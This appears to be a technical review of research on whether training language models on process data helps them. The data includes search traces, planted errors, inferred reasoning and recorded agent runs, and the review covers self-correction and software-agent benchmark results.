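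Qin and colleagues found two reasons why the clean model beat the search model on Countdown. The first is that the search model copied the flaws of the solver it learned from. It made more wrong turns on puzzles where the solver had made more, and the solver won only 57 per cent of the games. Enlarging the search model from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help, whereas the clean model improved with size. With no search to imitate, the clean model found shorter routes and needed fewer than ten attempts for most of the puzzles it solved.

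The other reason is that the search traces wrote out every step, so the model never had to work one out internally. When the team cut the last step from each line of search, so that the model had to look one move ahead without writing it out, it solved 124 of the 200 test puzzles and roughly matched the clean model.

*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) reports a related weakness. Whether a position can still lead to a solution depends only on the position, but transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained on full solver traces also relied on how the solver had reached it. In the long Countdown trace mentioned above, for example, the solver reaches the pair 24 and 6 by two different routes. Both are equally good because 24 − 6 gives the target, 18. A model that judges the pair differently depending on the route has learned a pattern from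 the traces that doesn't hold in the game.

### Why the answer depends on the game

The authors of the equal-cost comparison trace the difference between the two games to depth, meaning the number of decisions in a row that have to be right. A four-number Countdown game takes three moves. A hard Sudoku leaves 50 to 60 cells to fill. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model picks the right move seven times in ten. It gets three moves right in about a third of its attempts, so ten attempts almost guarantee a solution. It gets fifty right about once in 55 million attempts, and no realistic number of fresh starts will help. A model that can go back loses only the moves since its last good position. (Real Sudoku is kinder than this, because many cells have only one possible digit.)

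Qin and colleagues tested the idea by changing the depth of each game. When they joined two Countdown games into one, with eight numbers and an intermediate target, the clean model's lead shrank and sometimes reversed. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, the lead of the 38-million-parameter search model narrowed, but the result for a 17-million-parameter model was unclear. The evidence is consistent with the explanation but doesn't settle it, because each change also altered other things about the puzzles.

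Long tasks are deep by definition, so if the depth explanation is right, they should look more like Sudoku than Countdown, and training on records of backtracking should help. The clean model's method also needs an easy, reliable check on the final answer and the freedom to start again from nothing. Long tasks seldom offer these, and a team three weeks into rebuilding a payment system has neither.

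Reinforcement learning changed the ranking as well. After it, the Countdown search model solved nearly 70 per cent of the test puzzles at the largest budget, compared with 57 per cent for the solver that generated its training data. The clean model improved greatly on its first attempt, solving about four in ten puzzles, but its attempts also became more alike, so extra attempts helped little. Records of failed searches may therefore be more useful as a starting point for later training than as examples to copy.

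### From tiny models to pretrained ones

These experiments can establish cause and effect, which counts of web text can't. The researchers choose the training data, and the models in each pair share a design and a game, so the difference in their scores comes from the data. How far the result generalizes is much less clear. The models have between 3 and 250 million parameters and were trained on only one kind of puzzle. The whole position is always in the text, the rules never change, and each answer takes seconds. Even the choice of four starting numbers was made to limit length, because, as Gandhi and colleagues note, a written search with five can run to 60,000 tokens.

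By 2025 other groups had tried similar data on models that already knew ordinary language. The objection about model size does not apply to these experiments, but the tasks are still puzzles. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, fine-tuned models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on solutions written by a program. The solutions contained a fixed number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last good decision. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family. Arc 1D, the easiest of the three puzzles, asks for the rule that transforms a one-dimensional pattern.

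| Wrong turns in each training solution | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 38.6% | 11.8% |
| One | 92.1% | 59.4% | 20.8% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 89.3% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 28.0% |

The best number of wrong turns rises with puzzle difficulty, which fits the depth explanation. Too many do harm, and on Countdown three wrong turns per solution were worse than none. Training was also unstable. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 28.9 per cent on Sudoku after training with five wrong turns, but zero after training with one or ten. Cai and colleagues score a single answer per puzzle, so their Countdown result doesn't contradict the clean model's win at equal compute. They also found that warming a model up on incorrect solutions in the right format could still help the reinforcement learning that followed, so some of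 the benefit may come from the format and not from learning to recover from mistakes.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) report the least encouraging result in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They fine-tuned three pretrained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. They planted one to four errors in a fifth of the examples, and followed each error with an admission of the mistake and the correct step. On multiplication, this brought little or no gain over fine-tuning on clean solutions. On Sudoku, two of the models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing.

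The models had learned to spot planted errors, but they often missed natural errors, which a model makes by itself. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94 per cent of the planted errors but only 8 per cent of the natural errors made by a version of the same model fine-tuned on clean solutions. On multiplication, it recognised 78 per cent of the natural errors but corrected only 40 per cent.

The planted errors were fairly realistic. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues checked that their program could reproduce, digit for digit, at least 95 per cent of a sample of the models' own mistakes. They attributed the failure to context, since a model makes errors at particular points and the program inserted them at random. A plausible explanation is that a model makes a mistake where it rates the wrong step as likely to be right, and writing the step gives it no new evidence that the step is wrong.

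If that is correct, it limits how much a fuller web could help. A complete record of human trial and error would contain the mistakes people tend to make, but a model may need practice on its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason reinforcement learning, which supplies that practice, has done better at producing self-correction.

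## Self-correction in models trained only on text

A base model may be able to find and fix some of its own mistakes before any reinforcement learning. If it can, it learned to do so by predicting text, so the web contains some record of how people work, though a sparse one.

The opposite view, that reinforcement learning creates self-correction, became popular because of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek made this model by applying reinforcement learning to its base model, DeepSeek-V3, with no other post-training, and rewarded correct answers in the right format. The answers grew longer and more accurate, and the model began to reconsider what it had written, often after a word such as "wait". DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". Nobody had fine-tuned the model on examples of self-correction, so reinforcement learning seemed to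 have created it.

### Planting errors in a model's working

The AI company Essential AI looked for self-correction earlier in training in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). It tested 40 published checkpoints from OLMo-2, a family of open models, at sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The six sets of questions covered arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles, general knowledge and short programs.

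In one test, the team started from a correct worked solution and usually had a stronger model introduce small errors that led to a wrong answer. It gave the checkpoint the question and the faulty working, added the word "Wait," and let it continue. The other test used the checkpoints' own mistakes on questions that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong. The team gave each checkpoint its own faulty working, again with "Wait," at the end.

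In one case, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 38 billion tokens, about a four-hundredth of the K2 pretraining text, was given a planted error, wrote that 42.6 is not a whole number, and started again. Of the 240 pairings of a checkpoint with a question set, 231 included at least one recovery from a planted error, and 154 included at least one recovery from the checkpoint's own error. One recovery is a low bar, since one of the planted sets has 9,070 problems. The team also counted a correct final answer as reflection, even if nothing in the text acknowledged a mistake. On a true-or-false puzzle, a model can meet this standard by switching its answer.

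The trend over training is more informative. The table gives the correlation of the logarithm of pretraining compute with how often a checkpoint acknowledged an error and with how often it reached the right answer. A value of 1 would mean a perfectly steady rise, and 0 would mean no consistent trend.

| Question set | Planted errors: acknowledged | Planted errors: right answer | Own errors: acknowledged | Own errors: right answer |
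|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Programs, find the input | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Programs, find the output | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Word problems (GSM8K-Platinum) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

With more pretraining, models became steadily more likely to admit their own errors, but the link between pretraining and fixing those errors was much weaker. This is partly because the team had selected questions that every checkpoint had already failed, and some question sets had only about 50 questions. Still, Ye and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting and fixing errors in their small models.

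The team also varied the text added after the faulty working on one set of word problems. With nothing added, later checkpoints still recovered more often than earlier ones. They did much better with "Wait, I made a mistake" added. With only "Wait," added, accuracy fit the formula *r* × *a*(told) + (1 − *r*) × *a*(untold), where *r* is the share of answers that acknowledge an error, *a*(told) is accuracy after the explicit admission and *a*(untold) is accuracy with nothing added. Once a model had acknowledged a planted error, it did as well as if somebody had pointed it out, so the obstacle with planted errors was noticing them.

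Essential AI was surprised to find so much explicit reflection in models trained on ordinary web data, and left open which kinds of text were responsible. The finding counts against what the strong version of the argument claims about missing steps. But the experimenters supplied the word "Wait,", and a model working alone has to stop without that cue.

### How often base models do it unprompted

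Models trained only on text seldom correct themselves. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition mathematics problems to a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters, which reflected in about 0.6 per cent of its answers. A version fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1 reflected in nearly all of them. That comparison shows the effect of imitating a model trained with reinforcement learning, not the effect of reinforcement learning itself.

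Zhu and colleagues detected reflection by searching for words such as "wait", "recheck" and "reconsider". Their example from the base model is a numbered solution in which step 8 begins "Reconsider the relationship", so the 0.6 per cent measures the use of such words more than successful correction.

To see what the base model would do from a better starting point, they copied the fine-tuned model's working up to just before it wrote "wait" and had the base model continue. It now wrote a word of reflection in 18.6 per cent of cases, though the copied text is full of informal thinking aloud, which may itself have prompted the word. Another experiment measured accuracy instead of counting words. They computed the average difference between a model's internal state just before a reflection and its state at similar points with no reflection, then shifted the model's state in that direction while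 it worked. With no further training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went from about 45 to 57 per cent on the mathematics problems, but it didn't improve on graduate-level science questions.

DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero's base model, also reconsiders its reasoning while answering. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran it on 500 mathematics questions, and one answer included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but its answers that included reflection were not necessarily more accurate. According to *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025), most groups that repeated DeepSeek's training method reported reflection after reinforcement learning, but one group found it at the very start of training.

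However, some pretraining data also includes text generated by chat models. Liu and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Math was pretrained partly on questions and answers from such models, and they suspect this is why it answers questions so readily without a prompt. OLMo-2 is better evidence of what web text teaches.

### Backtracking in mathematical web pages

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to count four behaviours in 200,000 documents sampled from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical pages. The behaviours were verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining, which means reasoning from the goal towards the starting point. Backtracking and verification were infrequent, even though mathematical pages are a natural place to look for them. The K2 Team gave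 its impression of the web without a count like this, although this one relies on a model's judgement and covers only mathematics.

The researchers wanted to explain why the same reinforcement learning helped Qwen2.5 much more than Llama 3.2. Both models had 3 billion parameters and started with similarly low scores on Countdown, a number game, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama about 30 per cent. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model already checked its work and backtracked far more than the Llama model did. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters still seldom backtracked, so size alone didn't close the gap.

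They then sorted OpenWebMath documents into a set that showed the four behaviours and a control set that showed almost none. A language model rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, and they continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, about as many as 9,500 average web documents in the K2 collection. After the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, the model trained on text with the four behaviours matched Qwen, while the control model improved little.

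The small amount of training suggests that Llama needed to be nudged towards these behaviours more than taught them from scratch. However, the enriched text did not come purely from the web. The instructions for rewriting it asked for the four behaviours, while those for the control did not, so the rewriting model may have invented some of the backtracking. The experiment is good evidence that text showing the process helps later learning, but weaker evidence that the web contains enough such text.

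In a related test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Solutions with backtracking prepared it for reinforcement learning, and solutions with only wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the same behaviours. With filler text of the same length, Llama's accuracy stayed at 30 to 35 per cent. Reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the use of subgoals and backward chaining in models that had learned all four.

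### What reinforcement learning adds

In *SRPO* (2025), the Kwaipilot team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 base model with 32 billion parameters, first on mathematics and then on programming. The team saw little checking early on, and was surprised that self-reflection, correction and backtracking gradually became more frequent. But it measured this by counting answers that contained any word from a list that includes "but" and "maybe". The answers were also getting longer, which makes any given word more likely to appear.

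*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. The table shows five of its cases, with accuracy on 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | Training | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Reinforcement learning | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Reinforcement learning | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
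| Qwen2.5 32B | Fine-tuning on R1's reasoning | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Reinforcement learning | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

The 10.8 per cent is low partly because of the prompt. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning started from a base model that almost never wrote "wait". The word stayed almost absent in 17 of them, though accuracy across all 18 rose by a median of 42.9 points. Models usually picked up the word from reasoning text in their training data. In OLMo-3 it appeared during mid-training, a stage that included such text, although the timing doesn't show which documents were responsible. Reinforcement learning could then make the word much more frequent, as in the last row, but a different recipe applied to the same OLMo-3 base did not.

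A model can check its work without writing "wait", so these counts only measure how often models use the word. Kou and colleagues also tested whether the word was a response to errors, by having OLMo-3 continue partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences for 47.1 per cent of the faulty solutions and 19.9 per cent of the correct ones. Afterwards the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 per cent. Reinforcement learning made the model write "wait" more often, but it also made the model better at telling errors from correct steps.

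Human raters labelled 60 of OLMo-3's sentences without knowing which checkpoint had written each one. By their labels, the weighted rate of real revisions rose from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent over the same training. The labels from one of two AI judges gave the opposite trend on those sentences, a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent. Gandhi and colleagues also relied on AI judges for their counts. Essential AI checked its own judge against human labels. The judge missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the reflections, but those it flagged were nearly always correct.

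### Whether training elicits the skill or creates it

Growth in reflection during reinforcement learning is compatible with both readings. The Kwaipilot team trained on 8,192 answers at every step, 32 attempts at each of 256 questions. If its base model reflected as rarely as the small Qwen model, in 0.6 per cent of answers, the first step would have contained about 49 reflective answers, and training could reinforce those that happened to be correct. So a rare behaviour is enough to start from. Gandhi and colleagues argue that the behaviour must also be present at the start, since reinforcement learning can only amplify what appears in successful attempts.

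The OLMo-2 tests, DeepSeek-V3's reconsideration of its own work and the gain from steering Qwen's internal state all support the view that reinforcement learning brings out a skill the model already has. So does Llama's failure to improve until it had trained on text showing the right behaviours, though it might have developed them without that text in a longer run. The main evidence that reinforcement learning creates the skill is the size of the change in OLMo-3, which became better at telling errors from correct steps as well as more inclined to say "wait". However, OLMo-3 had already trained on reasoning text, so this result can't show that reinforcement learning builds the skill from nothing.

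The evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning draws out an ability to notice errors in short solutions that models already have from pretraining. Whether the same is true of repairing errors is more open, because models improved so unevenly with pretraining at repairing their own. Much of what reinforcement learning drew out may also have come from reasoning text that developers added, rather than from the web.

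Like the puzzle experiments, all these tests use problems that take minutes rather than days, and the mistake is usually only a few lines above the point where the model could correct it. In a long task, a misread requirement may surface days later as a fault in another part of the work, with no "Wait," to show where the mistake was made. The Kwaipilot team's programming results come closest to such work, though the problems were self-contained and had at most ten tests each. After reinforcement learning on programming alone, the model mostly wrote code straight away and did little checking. Training on mathematics taught it to check its work, and it then reasoned step by step on programming problems as well.

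## Experiments that reconstruct the missing process

The puzzle experiments could use a program to add mistakes to training text because the game had fixed rules. No set of rules specifies how an essay or a payment system was made, so a developer who wants to restore the process must either infer it from the finished product or record new work as it happens. Several groups have tried one or both since 2025, first on web pages and then on software, and most report gains. The results range from a gain of about 28 points to no measurable gain, and much of the difference comes from what the comparison model had already trained on.

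### Guessing the thoughts behind a page

Ruan and colleagues treat a passage of text, *X*, as the result of thoughts, *Z*, that the author never wrote down. An ordinary language model learns only the probability of the text, *p*(*X*). Theirs learns the joint probability of thoughts and text, *p*(*Z*, *X*) = *p*(*Z*) *p*(*X* | *Z*), so it first generates a thought and then the text that follows from it. The same model also learns *q*(*Z* | *X*), which infers the thoughts behind a given text.

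Web pages usually leave out the thinking behind them, so the experiment used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to write it. A program cut each document into chunks of about eight sentences, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the background knowledge and reasoning that led to each chunk. For example, one page on a statistical technique tells readers to shift their data so that the average is zero, but barely explains why. The inserted thought explains that without the shift, the technique measures the spread of the data wrongly and picks the wrong directions. During training, each thought had an equal chance of going before its chunk, which taught the model being trained to use thoughts, or after it, which taught that model to infer them.

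In the test, TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, continued pretraining on 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. Each version of the model trained on about 8 billion tokens in total, so most versions trained on the same material several times. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training text | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
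| The same raw pages, up to 16 times over | 5.74 | 5.76 |
| 8 billion tokens of raw pages, without repeats | 11.18 | 13.27 |
| Paraphrases of the pages | 11.06 | 12.43 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning written in | 19.36 | 21.08 |
| Raw pages with inferred thoughts | 25.38 | 33.59 |

The model trained on thoughts beat a model trained on nearly 17 times as much raw text. This strongly supports the weak version of the argument, that models learn inefficiently from finished work. But GPT-4o-mini has far more mathematical knowledge than TinyLlama, so its thoughts added new knowledge as well as steps that the original writers had left out. Paraphrases with reasoning, also written by GPT-4o-mini, account for about 70 per cent of the gain on competition problems.

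Ruan and colleagues also tried to do without the teacher. They started TinyLlama on 240 million tokens of pages with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini, then had it write its own thoughts for another 1.92 billion tokens. For each chunk the model proposed four thoughts, and a program gave each one a weight:

*w* = *p*(*Z*) *p*(*X* | *Z*) / *q*(*Z* | *X*)

The program then picked one thought at random, in proportion to the weights. A thought gets a high weight if it is plausible in itself and makes the author's next sentences easier to predict. Dividing by *q* corrects for thoughts the model proposes too often. When choosing between two otherwise equal thoughts, one of which makes the passage four times as probable, the program picks that one four times out of five. A new model trained on the pages with the chosen thoughts and then wrote thoughts for the next round.

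Scores on competition mathematics rose for three rounds and beat those of a model trained on the same number of tokens of raw text, so the gain doesn't come only from the teacher's knowledge. Scores on the easier word problems fell over the rounds but stayed above the raw-text baseline, and the decline disappeared after the models were fine-tuned on such problems.

A mathematician may spend a week on a lemma that fails before finding a proof. A thought about that week does little to make the printed proof more predictable, so the method gives it little weight. The method therefore recovers a good explanation of the finished text, which is useful for learning but isn't a record of how somebody wrote it.

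A later experiment suggests that the benefit is smaller outside mathematics tests. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of general web text and measured how well it predicted other web pages. A stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each training page at up to 32 points and wrote the reasoning that led from the text before each point to the text after it. Trained on pages with this reasoning inserted, the small model predicted web text as well as if it had trained on 1.80 times as much real data. The figure was 1.48 for plain paraphrases and 1.64 when all the paraphrases of a page were joined into one long document. The joined paraphrases closed half the gap between plain paraphrases and inferred reasoning without containing any inferred reasoning, so part of the benefit comes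 from longer, connected documents.

The two results are hard to compare directly. Ruan and colleagues measured success on exam problems, where a habit of writing out steps helps immediately. Kim and colleagues measured how well a model predicts what people write, and they point out that the earlier study found no such improvement on its mathematical pages. Inferred thoughts may help a model learn to answer questions more than they help it understand the web.

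### Simulated histories of software projects

Ruan and colleagues concede that a thought for every few sentences may miss the planning behind a research paper, a novel or a large program. Zeng and colleagues tried to reconstruct that planning for software. They gave a language model a repository's code, file structure and file dependencies, and had it write a story of agents building the project from scratch.

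In a printed example, a user asks for a simple calculator. The main agent reasons that the file of arithmetic operations must be written first because the demonstration script depends on it, and assigns each file to a sub-agent. The sub-agent writing the script reads the first file, finds a function that adds two numbers, and imports it. After a message that the write succeeded, the main agent declares the project complete.

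The language model wrote the thoughts and actions of simulated agents, and a program then corrected the record against the repository. When an agent "read" a file, the program inserted the real contents, and it replaced any code the agent "wrote" with the real final code. This keeps invented code out of the training data, but it also excludes most of what the reconstruction was supposed to restore. The simulated sub-agents have tools for reading, writing and reporting that they have finished, but none for running a program, so the record can't contain a failed test. Every file is also correct the first time an agent writes it.

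Dead ends can therefore appear only in the agent's thoughts. The instructions are to write a plausible path that leads to the exact code in the repository, without assuming that the agent has seen that code. So the agent can express doubt about how another file works, read the file and adjust its plan, but it can't build the wrong thing and discover the mistake later.

Zeng and colleagues then refined the thoughts in an optional second stage, which probably removed some of the doubt that remained in them. A model proposed two rewrites of each thought, and a program kept a rewrite only if it made the final code easier to predict. To hide the editing, the rewriting instructions also prohibited phrases that announce a correction, but people use the same phrases to mark a change of mind. The refined thoughts were more than twice as long as the originals and were better explanations of code that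 was already right.

The histories are also short. The repositories average about 4,900 tokens of code and the optimised histories about 12,100 tokens, less than half the length of an average agent run in the K2 collection. The method supplies some of the missing steps, but very little of the missing length and none of the missing feedback.

The effects on performance were correspondingly modest. Zeng and colleagues compared models that differed only in 12 per cent of the training mix, and the table gives some of their results. APTBench breaks agents' work into short questions that a base model can answer, such as choosing the next step in a plan or diagnosing an error.

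| Test | Raw code | Simulated histories | Simulated histories with refined thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent skills, overall (APTBench) | 29.02 | 30.10 | 29.65 |
| Fixing reported bugs (part of APTBench) | 33.72 | 34.84 | 33.80 |
| Setting up software (part of APTBench) | 20.61 | 21.01 | 21.61 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 34.76 | 36.59 | 37.20 |
| Long code, 64,000 tokens (LongCodeBench) | 27.37 | 31.05 | 30.26 |
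| Finding information in 64,000 tokens (Ruler) | 61.00 | 58.10 | 61.80 |

On the agent skills test, the gains are 1.08 and 0.63 points. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the best of the three models solved four more than the model trained on raw code. The model trained on histories with unrefined thoughts had the largest gain in the table, on long code, but it did worse than the raw code model at finding information in a text of the same length. Zeng and colleagues give one score per model and don't estimate how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

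The refined thoughts did worse than the unrefined ones on the agent skills test. On the test's open-ended planning part, raw code scored 16.11, the unrefined histories 13.42 and the refined ones 10.40. The histories may have scored lower than raw code because their planning is hindsight, though noise could also explain differences of this size.

### Behaviours written to order

The K2-Horizon team generated far more synthetic text than any of these experiments did, and its method shows how easily an attempt to add the process can produce more finished work instead. The team wanted to supply behaviours that it considers rare on the web. It built a search engine over 994 million documents, had a language model write about 6 million questions, and retrieved eight documents for each question. GPT-OSS-120B then used those documents to write texts that demonstrated a chosen behaviour. The options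 included 47 modes of reasoning, such as reasoning from first principles, and 58 genres, such as legal memoranda and lesson plans.

This produced 1.1 billion documents and 3.18 trillion tokens, nearly a third of all the synthetic text in the pretraining data. GPT-OSS-120B reasons at length before it answers, but the team kept only the final text. The model being pretrained is therefore trained on well-argued counterfactual analyses without the reasoning that led to them.

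Other parts of the K2 data keep the reasoning, including about 1.2 trillion tokens of mathematics solutions. But the team found the style of this reasoning monotonous and had a model rewrite much of it as study guides and dialogues, which came to about 2.1 trillion tokens. This turns a record of reasoning into something more polished, the reverse of what Zeng and colleagues did. The behaviour data is about 83 times as large as the tutoring dialogues described earlier, which come to only 38 billion tokens.

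The finished K2 models can't show how much the behaviour data helped, because four of them trained on the same corpus and comparing them shows only the effects of size and design. The team chose the mix of data by predicting how each mix would score at full scale. The predictions favoured a mix with a large share of web text, which is a mild sign that synthetic behaviour data doesn't simply replace web text.

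The K2 release allows a more direct test. For its synthetic programming problems, the team published one version with the full reasoning and another, of 790 billion tokens, with only the problem and the final answer. An outside group could train two models on matching samples and measure what the reasoning adds. The problems are exam-length, so the test would provide little evidence about long tasks, but no comparison of this kind exists at a similar scale.

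### Pull requests compared with real runs

The daVinci-Dev team compared reconstructed data with recorded data. The reconstructed data was 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests, arranged in the order an agent would need them, with the problem first, then the relevant files, then the edits. Pull requests omit the searching and most of the testing, so the team also recorded about 74,000 runs by an agent working on real software, which came to 3.1 billion tokens.

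The team tested the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. The agent has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes. Each figure is an average over four attempts at the whole benchmark.

After mid-training, most models received one of two kinds of fine-tuning. "Weak" fine-tuning used 0.11 billion tokens of public agent runs. "Strong" fine-tuning used the 18,500 successful runs among the team's own recordings, about 0.7 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

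| Data in mid-training | Fine-tuning | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Weak | 34.8 | 38.0 |
| All pull requests | Weak | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| None | Strong | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Python pull requests | Strong | 52.9 | 56.5 |
| All pull requests | Strong | 54.1 | 58.2 |
| All pull requests and agent runs | Strong | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| Agent runs | None | 43.7 | 47.1 |
| Agent runs and Python pull requests | None | 49.9 | 54.8 |

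After weak fine-tuning, pull requests improved the 72-billion-parameter model by 8.4 points. After strong fine-tuning, pull requests and agent runs together improved it by 1.9 points, which is nine or ten tasks out of 500. The 41.9 billion tokens of Python pull requests made no difference on their own.

Changing the fine-tuning data mattered much more. Without mid-training, moving from weak to strong data raised the score by 18.6 points. The strong data has about one hundredth as many tokens as the pull requests, but it contains the steps and feedback that pull requests lack.

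These results suggest that a model needs surprisingly little process data to learn the basic loop of acting, reading the result and acting again, provided that the data records real interaction. This counts against the strong version of the argument, since the model already had most of what it needed from pretraining. It is also in some tension with the team's own case for mid-training, which was partly that post-training alone may not teach some skills that agents need. The 18,500 runs added late closed nearly all of the gap here, whereas data added late in the arithmetic experiments of Ye and colleagues closed only part of it.

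Adding pull requests to the agent runs still helped the 72-billion-parameter model, raising its score from 47.1 to 54.8 without fine-tuning. The team argues that a model learns how to interact with a computer from the runs and how people change code from the pull requests. This is plausible, but successful runs also contain code changes, so a model trained on enough of them may need fewer pull requests.

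The figure of 18,500 may not apply to long tasks, because the fine-tuning data closely resembled the test. The team built its recorded tasks from pull requests on GitHub, as the benchmark's designers had done, and ran its agents in the same software as the test. A model may need few examples of fixing one bug but many more of a month-long project, and the experiment can't show whether this is true.

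The table is also evidence about whether a model has to see the whole loop in training or can assemble it from parts. An earlier system, Kimi-Dev, trained on about 150 billion tokens that mostly taught finding the right file and editing it as separate exercises. After weak fine-tuning, it scored about 46.0, a figure the daVinci-Dev team read from a published chart, compared with 46.4 for training on daVinci-Dev's bundled pull requests. Bundling reached about the same score with less than half the tokens, which fits the weak version of the argument. After strong fine-tuning, Kimi-Dev scored 56.2, slightly less than a model with no mid-training, even though the Kimi-Dev version used had already gone through reinforcement learning.

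### A recipe with the agent runs removed

Singhal and colleagues ran the most useful ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to see what it contributes. Their mid-training mix was mostly text people produced while building software, and a tenth of it was agent runs. They trained a Nemotron model from NVIDIA on 100 billion tokens of the mix, and another on a version without the agent runs. Then they fine-tuned both, along with a model that had no mid-training, on the same 100 billion tokens of agent runs.

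| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Mix without agent runs | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| Full mix | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

Training on the mix of pull requests, repositories, commit histories and logs without agent runs raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 0.8 points, or four tasks. The agent runs accounted for the other three points. The daVinci-Dev team had also found, with a different model and different data, that text left behind by software development adds little once the model has trained on enough real runs. Each comparison rests on a single training run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise.

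Their result also suggests that a small number of runs may not be enough. All three models were fine-tuned on more than a hundred times as many tokens as daVinci-Dev's strong set contains, and about 10 billion more tokens of agent runs still helped. Variety may be one reason, since the runs in the mix came from more than ten harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions).

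The gains were largest in unfamiliar harnesses. Without mid-training, the model solved 59.7 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks in the harness used for the main tests and 42 to 52 per cent in five others. The full mix raised the average across all six harnesses by 11.6 points, while the mix without agent runs raised it by 1.8. A model can therefore look competent at a kind of work partly because it has learned the conventions of one tool.

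Unlike finished products, agent runs contain the computer's replies as well as the model's actions, so researchers must choose whether to train the model to predict both or only the actions. Singhal and colleagues compared the two using an earlier version of their fine-tuning. Training on the replies as well lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified from 37.8 to 27.5 per cent. Replies such as file listings and test logs are long and noisy, and predicting them may take capacity away from choosing good actions. If so, the training text needs to include the replies for the model to read, but the model doesn't need to learn to predict them.

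Mid-training also seems to have helped the model use its context window more efficiently. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, the share of attempts that failed because the agent filled its 256,000-token window fell from 4.1 per cent to 0.6 per cent after 500 billion tokens of mid-training. On long tasks, where an agent has to choose what to keep in context, this could matter more than a few points of accuracy.

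### Short tests and a flawed benchmark

Almost all of this evidence comes from exam-length tasks. MATH, GSM8K and HumanEval consist of self-contained problems. A SWE-bench task asks for one change to an existing project, and the daVinci-Dev team stopped its agent after 100 steps. Singhal and colleagues gave agents one hour for each Terminal-Bench task, whereas an average EdgeBench task represents days of human work. The experiments can show that process data helps with short tasks, but testing whether it helps more with long ones, as the argument implies, requires including long tasks.

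Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page about the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the 500-problem benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

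These flaws distort a comparison between two versions of one model less than they distort either version's score, because both versions face the same faulty tests. The daVinci-Dev team also repaired a few tests by hand, and both teams removed the benchmark's repositories from their pull-request data. But a gain of 1.9 points is small when a correct answer can fail on 82 problems, since a model could pass a few of them by matching details the task never specified.

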